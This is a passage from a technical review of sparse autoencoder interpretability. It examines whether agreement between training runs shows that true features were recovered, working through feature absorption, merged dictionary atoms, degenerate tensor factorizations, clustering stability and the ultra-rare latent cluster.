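- The number of features is at most proportional to $d$, all features are about equally common, and pairs of features occur together about as often as they would by chance.
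- Active coefficients average zero, so they take both signs, and none is close to zero.
- Every starting column lies within a small constant times $1/\log d$ of its true column.

With about $mk$ fresh samples per step, up to logarithmic factors, they prove that after $s$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D^{(s)}_i-D_i\rVert^2 \le (1-\tau)^s\,\lVert D^{(0)}_i-D_i\rVert^2+O(k/d)$$

for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1/2. The starting condition does most of the work. When the columns are already close, thresholding picks out the right features with the right signs, and the average update then moves each column toward its true position.

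A random start is much too far from the true features for the theorem to apply. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match to a true feature has a cosine of about 0.13, or a distance of 1.32. The theorem requires a distance below about 0.15, even if its unspecified constant is as large as 1. Arora and colleagues give a separate procedure for finding a suitable start under the same assumptions, but standard SAE training does not include it.

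### Why well-trained runs should agree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about agreement itself. They compare an SAE trained on $N$ activations with one trained on a random fraction of them, and assume four things:

1. Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and loss.
2. As $N$ grows, the average loss on each sample converges to the loss on the whole population of activations, uniformly over all possible SAEs.
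3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. All SAEs that minimize the population loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to order, and any SAE whose directions differ from these by a fixed amount has a loss that is higher by a fixed amount.

The conclusion is that the distance between the two sets of directions, after the best reordering, goes to zero in probability:

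$$\min_P\lVert \bar D_1-\bar D_2P\rVert_F \to 0,$$

and likewise for the encoders.

To see why, write $R$ for the population loss, $R^\star$ for its minimum and $\hat R$ for the loss on a run's sample. Let $\alpha$ be the largest gap between $\hat R$ and $R$ over all SAEs, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which the trained SAE $\hat\theta$ misses the lowest sample loss. If $\theta^\star$ is a minimizer of $R$, then

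$$R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\hat\theta)+\alpha\le\hat R(\theta^\star)+\eta+\alpha\le R^\star+2\alpha+\eta.$$

Premises 2 and 3 make $\alpha$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero, so the population loss of each trained SAE approaches the minimum. Premise 4 implies that an SAE with nearly the minimum loss has directions close to the minimizer's. Both runs therefore learn dictionaries close to the same minimizer, and so close to each other.

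As an invented example, suppose that any dictionary at least 0.1 away from the minimizer's has a loss at least 0.02 above the minimum. If $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\eta = 0.004$, each run's loss is at most 0.014 above the minimum. Each run's dictionary must then be within 0.1 of the minimizer's, and the two runs' dictionaries must be within 0.2 of each other.

Ghosh and colleagues state the theorem for different amounts of data, but the argument also applies to different seeds. It requires only that each run come close to minimizing the same population loss, whatever its initial weights.

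The four premises require the loss to have a single best set of directions, and the runs agree because they all approach it. None of the premises involves the generating dictionary $D$. Concluding that the runs have found $D$ requires a fifth premise, that this best set is $D$, and agreement between the runs is not evidence for that.

The theorem is more informative when runs disagree, because if they still disagree as data and training increase, at least one premise must be false. When seeds share an objective and a training set, the argument applies to the sample loss instead of $R$, so sampling error can't explain the disagreement. Either training is stopping short of the minimum or quite different dictionaries have almost the same loss. Neither implies that the model lacks the features.

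### A unique minimizer that is wrong

A small invented example satisfies the premises, at least for the decoder, and still gives the wrong answer. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing "music" and "jazz". Jazz is a kind of music, so $v$ never occurs without $u$. Suppose 80% of the inputs contain neither feature ($x=0$), 10% are music other than jazz ($x=u$), and 10% are jazz ($x=u+v$).

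As the penalty weight $\lambda$ becomes small, training approaches the SAE with the lowest L1 penalty among the two-latent SAEs that reconstruct every input exactly.

| Decoder directions | Cost of $u$ | Cost of $u+v$ | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ (the truth) | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.24 |

The wrong dictionary has a lower average loss than the correct one, and no dictionary does better. When the directions are unit vectors, the coefficients for an input sum to at least the input's length, with equality only if every active direction is parallel to the input. A nonzero bias would not help, because moving the bias a distance $t$ from zero adds $0.8t$ to the average loss and removes at most $0.2t$.

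So every run that reaches the minimum learns the same two directions, and none learns $v$. The nearest latent has a cosine of 0.71 with $v$, just enough to pass the customary threshold. The encoder is not at fault, because ReLU readings along $u-v$ and $\sqrt2\,v$ produce exactly these codes. (Other encoders would produce them too, so only the decoder half of the theorem applies.)

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the problem is general. Building on Gribonval and Schnass's approach, Dorrell derives conditions that any local minimum of the L1 objective must satisfy, whatever produced the data. The condition for two features rescales each feature's activity by subtracting its mean and then dividing by the absolute value of the lowest result. Minus the cosine between the features' directions must lie in the range that one feature's rescaled activity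 covers while the other feature is off.

Independent sparse features meet this condition at any angle. But the jazz feature is always at its lowest value when the music feature is off, so the range is the single point −1 and the cosine would have to be 1. A broad feature and a narrower one that depends on it therefore cannot keep separate directions at any local minimum. This is one explanation of feature absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over part of a broader feature's role.

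### Which assumptions SAEs meet

Correlated features are probably the most serious obstacle, since many features of language depend on each other, as jazz and music do. The uniqueness theorems require features to occur in varied combinations, and Arora and colleagues assume that any two features are close to independent. Peng and colleagues point out that if two features always occur together, nothing in the data can separate them.

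SAEs also use one learned encoder to compute all their codes, instead of searching for the best sparse code for each activation, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes as amortized inference. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best ones for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the standard encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, must have a nonzero gap in a setting where exact recovery is possible in principle.

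There are exceptions, such as the music example. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that if no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the true features are an optimal SAE solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. The three vectors at 120 degrees described earlier satisfy the inner-product condition. But at most $2d$ directions can satisfy it in $d$ dimensions, so the limit is 1,536 for a model with 768 dimensions.

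Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much the encoder matters by replacing it with one that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001, and the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.93 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, the error also fell, from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between runs dropped from 0.86 to 0.80. They conclude that optimization is the main remaining barrier for this model, which would make premise 3 the one that fails. However, the results would look much the same if several dictionaries had nearly equal loss, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

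Other assumptions fail by wide margins:

- Nelson and colleagues use 40 active latents in 768 dimensions. Arora and colleagues' limit is about 4, if $\mu$ and the unspecified constant are both 1.
- Their standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M has an error of 0.166 on activations of length one, so a typical error is about 0.4 of the activation's length. Uniqueness with noise requires errors small enough to keep the columns of $D$ apart.
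- They train on 512 million tokens, not $10^{98}$.
- Nobody knows the true number of features. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee disappears if the dictionary is only slightly too large.

Peng and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for dictionaries that are too small. Such a dictionary approximately recovers the most prevalent true features if the sparsity is right, the training data are well behaved, and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. With an adjustment, the result extends to hierarchies, where a large enough dictionary should contain both the broad feature and the narrow one. This is compatible with Dorrell's result because Peng and colleagues' objective fixes the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty.

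All these conditions are sufficient, and Garfinkle and Hillar note that nobody has shown theirs to be necessary. An SAE that violates them might still recover true features, but the theorems wouldn't be a reason to think so.

### The best case for agreement

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between independent runs. They argue that the runs must agree for their results to be true, because if two runs find different dictionaries, at most one can be right.

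They also prove a theorem that comes closer to connecting the two. It assumes low reconstruction error instead of a unique minimizer. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct every activation with error at most $\varepsilon$, the features occur in varied enough combinations, and the latents active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular as a group. Then the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs nearly match, and the differences vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

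If a generating dictionary exists and meets the same conditions, it can replace one of the two SAEs, with an encoder that returns the true coefficients. Every sufficiently accurate run must then learn a dictionary close to the generating one. Recovery under these conditions therefore predicts that runs will agree, and a researcher who sees agreement has passed a test that could have failed. Song and colleagues rely on a similar link when they propose consistency as a proxy for recovery, and they checked this proxy on synthetic data.

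Reappearance across seeds is still about equally likely whether a feature is real structure or an artifact of a unique but wrong minimizer, like the merged direction in the music example. Changing the dictionary size can be a better test. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that features in a small SAE will persist in all larger ones. Dorrell shows that under the L1 objective, widening the dictionary keeps splitting directions until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Continual splitting would not predict this, but a wrong direction that the objective favors at every size would also persist.

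## Wrong and degenerate solutions that every run can reach

The merged direction in the music and jazz example is a case of feature absorption. The broad feature, music, has direction $f_1$ and the narrow one, jazz, has direction $f_2$, again perpendicular and of length one. A jazz input is $f_1+f_2$. Replacing $f_2$ in the true dictionary with the merged direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ cuts the L1 penalty on this input from 2 to 1.41.

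### A downhill path to absorption

A run that starts at the true dictionary can reach the merged one without its loss ever rising. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, give the two latents these directions:

$$\text{decoder: } f_1,\ \ \frac{f_2+\delta f_1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{encoder: } f_1-\delta f_2,\ \ \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,f_2$$

On $f_1$ alone, only the first latent fires, with strength 1. On $f_1+f_2$, the latents fire with strengths $1-\delta$ and $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and their contributions add up to $(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$. So the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. Meanwhile the cost of this input,

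$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$, where the first latent has stopped firing on $f_1+f_2$ altogether.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a version of this proof in which the decoder directions can have any length, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. They also trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only with another, without changing how often it occurred. The dependent feature's latent absorbed the direction of the broader feature, while the latents for the other two features stayed accurate.

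They found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. One latent fired on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short", a latent for that word fired instead. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labeled activations to get a reference direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent would have.

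Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They varied width and sparsity but not the seed, so the results don't show whether absorption affects the same words in separate runs.

Absorption can also help TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. If an input contains $k+1$ features, including $f_1$ and $f_2$, a TopK SAE with the true dictionary has to leave one out. With the merged dictionary, it can reconstruct the whole input from $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B.

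### Is the merged direction an artifact?

The merged direction describes something real, since every jazz input has the activation $f_1+f_2$. The activations alone can't show which dictionary is correct, because inputs at 0, $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ are equally consistent with two nested features (music and jazz) and two mutually exclusive features (jazz and all other music). The nested dictionary is correct here only because the example assumes that the model writes music and jazz separately.

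Checking how the model uses the activation can settle the question. If a later layer uses $f_1$ on jazz inputs as well as on other music, the model has a general music feature, and the gap in the SAE's music latent is an artifact. Chanin and colleagues ran this kind of test by prompting the model to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. But once they had taken the S direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect, so the model was using the S direction on "short" too. The co-occurrence in this case is real, but the exception in the "starts with S" latent comes from the SAE.

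It can also help if the strength of music varies independently of jazz, because jazz inputs then no longer lie along one line and a single latent can't reconstruct them all. Chanin and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and still found partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the narrow feature's latent fired at 1.27 and the broad feature's at only 0.22. When the broad feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent stopped firing. The SAE still represented the broad feature inaccurately, even though the activations contained evidence of two separate features.

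Dorrell tested whether a real SAE avoids nested features, as the theory of L1 dictionary learning predicts. On the kind of text used for training, no pair among about 3,700 active latents of an SAE for GPT-2 violated the predicted condition. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words fired on French text every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" fired. Whether two latents are nested can therefore depend on the text. If a researcher trained many seeds and never found nested features, the result would reflect the loss and the training data and would not show whether the model has hierarchies.

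### Too few latents, and variables that are usually on

Absorption needs a latent for each feature. When an SAE has fewer latents than features, minimizing reconstruction error can be enough to make a latent mix features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an SAE with a single latent and the same two nested features. The latent included some of $f_2$, and its cosine with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $f_1$. The mixture appeared about equally in the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption affects them differently. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent instead included a negative component of $f_2$.

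With music and jazz in the same proportions as before, the best single direction without a bias is about $0.85f_1+0.53f_2$. Every run that minimizes the squared error learns this direction. It has a cosine of 0.85 with $f_1$, so a researcher using the 0.7 threshold would count the music feature as recovered.

A variable that is usually on produces a different error. If activations vary along only one direction and the L1 penalty is very small, the SAE needs a bias $b$ and latents that represent the distance from $b$. The average L1 norm of these latents is $\mathbb{E}|x-b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median. If the variable takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, that value is the median, all other inputs lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, inputs lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

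Dorrell derives this result to explain why SAEs trained on Gemma 2 learned pairs of opposite latents that fired on 10% to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappeared when other researchers used an activation function that allows negative coefficients. Such a pair could recur in every seed even if the model has only one variable, so the number of recurring latents isn't a count of the model's features.

### Merged features and dead latents

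So far, the wrong dictionary has had the lowest loss. Runs can also stop at a dictionary that is worse than the true one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this possibility with a simplified loss that counts only inputs with one active feature:

$$\tilde L = \sum_d M_d\,\lVert w_d - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}w_d)\rVert^2.$$

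Here $w_d$ is the direction of feature $d$, and its weight $M_d$ is the probability that it occurs alone times its average squared strength.

They prove that this loss is piecewise biconvex. Within any region where each feature keeps activating the same latents, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder if the encoder stays fixed, and convex in the encoder if the decoder stays fixed. It need not be convex in both together. For example, $(1-de)^2$ is convex in each variable when the other is fixed, but it is zero at $d=e=1$ and at $d=e=-1$, and 1 at the midpoint between them.

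At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder within the region. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features of equal weight, two latents and $k=1$. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as $(f_1+f_2)/2$, and the second is dead. Each feature has a squared error of 1/2, so the total loss is 1, whereas the true dictionary has a loss of 0. No small step lowers the loss, because the dead latent is never selected as the one active latent and so gets no gradient.

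Merging and death occur together here. If each feature activates exactly one latent and two features share a latent, an SAE with as many latents as features must have at least one dead latent.

Tang and colleagues then state a much broader theorem. If some encoder can produce a given division of the features among latents, and at least one latent handles several features, they claim that a partial minimum with that division exists. But their proof mistakenly replaces each feature's direction with a single number in the encoder's gradient.

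Two perpendicular features with weights 2 and 1 give a counterexample. Suppose one latent responds equally to both. Its best decoder direction is $(2f_1+f_2)/3$. With that decoder fixed, the best responses are 1.2 to $f_1$ and 0.6 to $f_2$, a ratio of 2 to 1. Each further update of the decoder and then the encoder doubles the ratio, to 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. The latent drifts toward $f_1$, and it doesn't respond to both features at any partial minimum. If the other latent stays dead throughout, $f_2$ ends up with no latent.

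The theorem's conclusion still holds in some cases, such as when the two directions have a positive inner product. A shared latent along their main axis is then a partial minimum even if the weights differ. So wrong partial minima exist, but not for every division of the features.

Even a correct version of the theorem would count the minima where training could stop, not the runs that reach them. Training might almost never reach some of these minima, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove where gradient-based training converges. If there are many such minima, runs with different initializations should often end in different ones, which would produce run-specific artifacts. The drift toward heavily weighted features may be an exception, because it would leave the same rare features without latents in every run.

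Their experiments test the theory only indirectly. In one, they trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling dead latents lowered the final loss. Resampling may have helped the SAE escape a partial minimum, but the loss could also have fallen because a dictionary with more working latents can fit more. In another, they built data from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. The average best match to a true feature was 0.983 for a TopK SAE but only 0.205 for a ReLU SAE, not far above the chance level of about 0.14.

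### Duplicated and merged atoms

Classical dictionary learning, where the columns of a dictionary are called atoms, has a well-documented case of wrong solutions that persist. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied the ITKrM algorithm, which repeats two steps. For each signal, it selects the few atoms whose inner products with it are largest in absolute value and rebuilds the signal from them. It then updates each atom by averaging, over the signals for which that atom was selected, the atom's own contribution plus the part of the signal that the reconstruction missed.

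Schnass generated noisy signals, each combining two of 48 known atoms in 32 dimensions, and ran the algorithm from ten random starts. Four runs recovered 46 atoms and six recovered 44. In every run, for every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one correct atom twice and one equal mixture of the two missing ones.

To see why this arrangement lasts, suppose two learned atoms equal $\phi_1$ and a third equals $(\phi_2+\phi_3)/\sqrt2$, where $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are perpendicular true atoms.

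- A signal containing $\phi_2$ but not $\phi_3$ selects the mixture, because their inner product is 0.71 and the other learned atoms barely overlap with $\phi_2$.
- The mixture contributes $(\phi_2+\phi_3)/2$, and the reconstruction misses $(\phi_2-\phi_3)/2$. These add up to $\phi_2$.
- Signals containing only $\phi_3$ give $\phi_3$ in the same way. If both kinds are equally common, the average points along $\phi_2+\phi_3$, and the mixture stays where it was.
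- Both copies of $\phi_1$ respond mainly to signals containing $\phi_1$, so neither moves toward the missing atoms.

Schnass explains that runs get into this state when two starting atoms happen to lie near the same true atom. Training pulls both toward it, leaving another true atom with no learned atom to match it. The error therefore takes the same form in every run, but the atoms involved depend on the starting point.

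Cross-seed agreement should work well against errors of this kind. The 48 atoms form 1,128 possible pairs. If all were equally likely to merge, two runs with two mixtures each would share one about once in 280 comparisons, while most correct atoms would return every time. But Schnass suggests that a missing atom tends to merge with the atom it most resembles, so the same mixture could keep returning if two true directions were unusually close.

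Schnass's remedy is to replace one of the duplicates. A random replacement learns slowly because it overlaps little with any true atom, so the algorithm seldom selects it. At the wrong solution, the reconstruction error is mostly proportional to $\phi_2-\phi_3$, so the algorithm can learn a good replacement from the errors. In Schnass's experiments on synthetic data, this always led to full recovery. Resampling in SAEs is similar, but it usually targets dead latents, so it would miss a duplicated atom whose copies are both active.

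Duplicates can also make latents with matching decoder directions fire on different inputs, since one run might use the first copy where another uses the second. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

### Cancelling pairs in tensor factorization

A tensor with three indices is a three-way array of numbers, such as many people's answers to many questions on several occasions. CP decomposition, also called CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, approximates a tensor by a sum of terms $x\otimes y\otimes z$, each with entries $x_iy_jz_k$. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such terms that add up to it exactly.

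For matrices, which have two indices, a best approximation of any given rank always exists. de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, prove that this fails for tensors with three or more indices. Their main example, in its symmetric form, is

$$A_n = n\Big(a+\frac{b}{n}\Big)^{\otimes3}-n\,a^{\otimes3},$$

where $x^{\otimes3}$ means $x\otimes x\otimes x$. Multiplying out the first term gives $n\,a^{\otimes3}$, which cancels, plus

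$$A = a\otimes a\otimes b+a\otimes b\otimes a+b\otimes a\otimes a$$

and some leftovers that shrink as $n$ grows. The tensor $A$ has rank 3, but the two-term approximation comes as close to it as one likes. There is no best one, because a larger $n$ always does better.

If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length one, the leftovers have size $\sqrt{3/n^2+1/n^4}$. The size of $A$ itself is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

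| $n$ | Cosine between $a+b/n$ and $a$ | Sizes of the two terms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.894 | 2.8 and 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 10.2 and 10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 100 and 100 | 0.017 |

As the fit improves, the terms become larger and more alike, and they cancel almost completely. Neither term points along $b$ or describes a part of $A$ in any useful sense. De Silva and Lim connect such diverging terms to a degeneracy that psychometricians and chemometricians already knew from using CP decomposition on real data. They also prove that the three-way tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor has a nonzero chance of being one.

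Different starts need not reach exactly the same pair. Another approximation of $A$ is

$$\frac n2\Big(a+\frac bn\Big)^{\otimes3}-\frac n2\Big(a-\frac bn\Big)^{\otimes3},$$

whose error is only $1/n^2$, or 0.01 at $n=10$. But a comparison between the two solutions at $n=10$ would match one vector perfectly and the other with a cosine of 0.995. By any usual threshold, the runs would agree.

Any two-term approximation that comes ever closer to $A$ must have terms that grow without limit. If the terms stayed bounded, they would converge to two terms that sum to $A$, which is impossible because $A$ has rank 3. Since the sum of the growing terms stays bounded, they must nearly cancel, so they must be nearly parallel. For this $A$, the only direction they can share is $a$. Better optimization therefore strengthens the agreement between runs without making the components any more meaningful. This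 argument covers only runs that fit $A$ well, and a run that stops early could end up elsewhere.

### Stable clusterings with the wrong number of clusters

Clustering researchers faced the same question about recurrence years before SAEs. K-means divides data into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its mean. Von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability* that a popular way to choose the number is to pick the one that gives the most stable results. This method assumes that the results will vary if the number is wrong.

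Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál studied what the stability of a clustering measures. The main results of this line of work, as summarized in *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019), are that K-means is stable if and only if its objective has a unique global minimum, and that several minima related by a symmetry make it unstable. In this theory, each run uses a different sample of data and finds the best clustering of that sample.

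This is far from finding the right number of clusters. Suppose the data form three tight, equally large groups on a line, and K-means is set to find two clusters.

| Positions of the groups | Best division into two clusters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 10 | {0, 1} and {10} | Stable |
| 0, 5 and 10 | {0, 5} and {10}, tied with {0} and {5, 10} | Unstable |

Two clusters is the wrong number in both cases. In the first, every large sample leads to the same merger, because grouping 1 with 10 would give a much worse value of the objective than grouping 0 with 1. In the second, the possible mergers tie, and small sampling differences decide between them. Stability shows that the objective has a single best solution, which can be true even when the number of clusters is wrong.

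A clustering with too many clusters can also be stable. If one of three groups is much wider than the others, K-means with four clusters will usually split that group in every run.

### Which results carry over to SAEs

The path to absorption at the start of this section uses an ordinary ReLU encoder, so its proof applies directly to SAEs with two such features. Dorrell's results are for dictionary learning where the codes can take any nonnegative values. They also apply to an SAE if its encoder can produce the best codes, as it can in the music and jazz example. For other SAEs, the results are a prediction, which the GPT-2 test supports.

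Tang and colleagues analyze actual SAEs, but under severe restrictions. They bound the difference between their simplified loss and the full reconstruction loss by $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $n$ is the number of features, $1-S$ is the largest chance that any one feature is active, and $C$ is the largest possible squared error. Their theorem allows $1-S$ to be as high as $1/n$, but the bound then equals $C$ and is uninformative. The bound is useful only if the average input has far fewer than one active feature, whereas SAEs for language models often use dozens of latents per token.

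The duplicated and merged atoms carry over to SAEs only by analogy. Schnass's argument is a sketch, and it concerns a different update rule and coefficients whose random signs make many unwanted contributions average out, whereas SAE coefficients are usually nonnegative. The update rule also matters. When features have unequal frequencies, ITKrM would hold a merged atom at an unequal mixture of them as long as signals kept selecting it, but the latent in the counterexample to Tang and colleagues' theorem drifts to one feature.

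The analogy with tensors is weaker still, because an SAE approximates a matrix of activations as a product of two matrices, and de Silva and Lim's result specifically excludes matrices. An L1 penalty also discourages cancelling pairs, since at $n=10$ the two terms would add about 20 to the penalty. TopK training has no such penalty, but the tensor theorem doesn't imply that it produces these pairs.

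The theorem covers K-means, which is close to an extreme case of an SAE with one active latent whose coefficient is always 1, but it doesn't cover SAEs in general. Ghosh and colleagues prove a counterpart of one direction for SAEs, that runs agree if they all approach a unique minimum. The converse, that agreement implies a unique minimum, doesn't carry over, because SAE runs are rarely guaranteed to have found the best solution, and runs with the same starting directions can agree even if many other dictionaries fit just as well.

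## Ultra-rare features that share one direction in every run

In October 2023, researchers described a large group of SAE latents that formed again under a new seed and that nobody could interpret. In an appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent fires, and many of the plots had two peaks. In one run, the first peak was near one token in 100,000 and the second near one in 10 million. Almost all the latents around the first peak were interpretable, but almost none around the second were. Bricken and colleagues named the second group the "ultralow density cluster".

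In many small experiments, firing frequency alone separated the ultra-rare latents from the frequent ones. In wide dictionaries with a heavy L1 penalty, the two groups overlapped in frequency, but they could still be separated by the latent's encoder bias and by the inner product of its encoder direction $e$ with its decoder direction $d$. The inner product measures whether a latent writes back what it detects. If an activation contains $c$ units of $d$, that component contributes $c\,(e\cdot d)$ to the latent's pre-activation, so $e\cdot d$ should be close to 1 for the reconstruction to have the right strength. It was close to 1 for the frequent latents but spread widely on both sides of zero for the ultra-rare ones.

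Bricken and colleagues wrote that the cluster "appears to be an artifact of the autoencoder training process", though they had not found its source. Another researcher had reported that year that cosine similarities between dictionaries had two peaks, the lower one at chance level. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cluster partly explained these two peaks.

### Nanda's replication

Bricken and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and Neel Nanda wrote *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a different one-layer language model, using an L1 penalty and 2 billion tokens. No latents were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In Anthropic's main SAE, only 7% fired that rarely and another 4% were dead. Nanda thought his simpler resampling scheme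 might explain the difference.

Nanda averaged the encoder directions of the roughly 9,800 ultra-rare latents and found that 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that average. On one input, 95% of these latents fired together. But their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions.

Nanda then trained a second SAE from another seed. It also had a cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine of 0.96. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance doesn't explain the match. Nanda concluded that the direction was probably "a true thing about the model". Bricken and colleagues published a summary of this work on the same page as their own opposite conclusion.

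Nanda was less sure in the comments under the post. One reader asked why an SAE would need thousands of output vectors for latents that fire on the same inputs. Nanda replied that the cluster was probably a strange training artifact that had latched onto some strange property of transformers. He called its return under a second seed "by far the weirdest result", because a mere artifact should not reappear.

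However, only the encoder directions of these latents recurred across runs. The cluster would look almost perfectly stable if encoder directions were compared, but the similarity between decoder directions would be near chance, which is about 0.09 for the best match in a dictionary of this size. These latents would fail Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires both directions to match.

### The dying-latent explanation

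Another commenter on Nanda's post suggested that ultra-rare latents are on their way to being dead and haven't got there yet. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is useless for reconstruction. Whenever the latent fires, it adds to both the L1 penalty and the error, so training adjusts the encoder to make it fire less often and more weakly. The best encoder direction for that purpose is roughly

$$\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)\big].$$

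This expression doesn't depend on the decoder or on where the latent started. If the result also depends little on the bias $b$, every failed latent ends up pointing in the same direction.

The gradient shows how a latent would get there. It equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x\,\mathbf{1}\{w\cdot x+b>0\}\big],$$

which is the average input on which the latent fires, multiplied by how often it fires. Each training step subtracts a little of that average from $w$. If the inputs have a common mean, all the failed latents subtract it.

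As an illustration with made-up data, suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and a mean $\mu$ of length 3, $w$ has length 1, and $b=-1$.

| Direction of $w$ | Average of $w\cdot x+b$ | Firing rate | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the mean | 2 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Perpendicular to the mean | −1 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| Against the mean | −4 | 0.00003 | 0.000007 |

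A latent that starts perpendicular to the mean fires on 16% of inputs. The average of those inputs is $\mu+1.5w$, so the update shortens $w$ and turns it away from the mean. By the time $w$ points directly against the mean, the latent fires 5,000 times less often. In Nanda's batches of 4,096 activations, it would fire in only about one batch in eight and get no gradient from the data in the others. So a dying latent can stay in the ultra-rare range for a long time. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training killed more of the cluster.

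But the illustration can't be literally right, because it makes the shared direction the exact opposite of the average activation, and Nanda had looked for a connection between the two and found none. Nanda also ruled out the singular vectors of the activations (their main directions of variation) and a link with unusually large activations. The texts that activated the cluster most strongly had no obvious theme, and edits that preserved their meaning could weaken the response. The commenter replied that a direction chosen through a nonlinearity doesn't have to show up in linear tools such as singular vectors, and that if the direction was chosen to prevent firing, the inputs that do make it fire need not be meaningful.

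Unequal variances are enough to remove the conflict with the mean. For Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and $b=0$, the firing rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it is lowest when $w$ is proportional to $-\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the neurons vary independently, this weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Take two invented neurons, a loud one with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, and a quiet one with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. A latent pointing against the mean relies almost entirely on the loud neuron and fires on 16% of inputs. The best direction puts 90 times as much weight on the quiet neuron and fires on 0.08%. Its cosine with the mean is only −0.11, so a researcher who compared the two would probably see no relation.

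### The quiet neurons

In February 2024, Anthropic reported that Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan had probably identified the shared direction. The ultra-rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the dataset.

In their explanation, subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ turns a neuron that rarely activates into a nearly constant, nonzero input to the encoder. A weight of the opposite sign on that neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation by about the same amount on every input, just as a more negative encoder bias would. So when the gradient pushes the latent to fire less, training lowers the encoder bias and also increases the magnitude of these weights. The weights on all the other neurons shrink toward zero because the latent never found a useful decoder direction.

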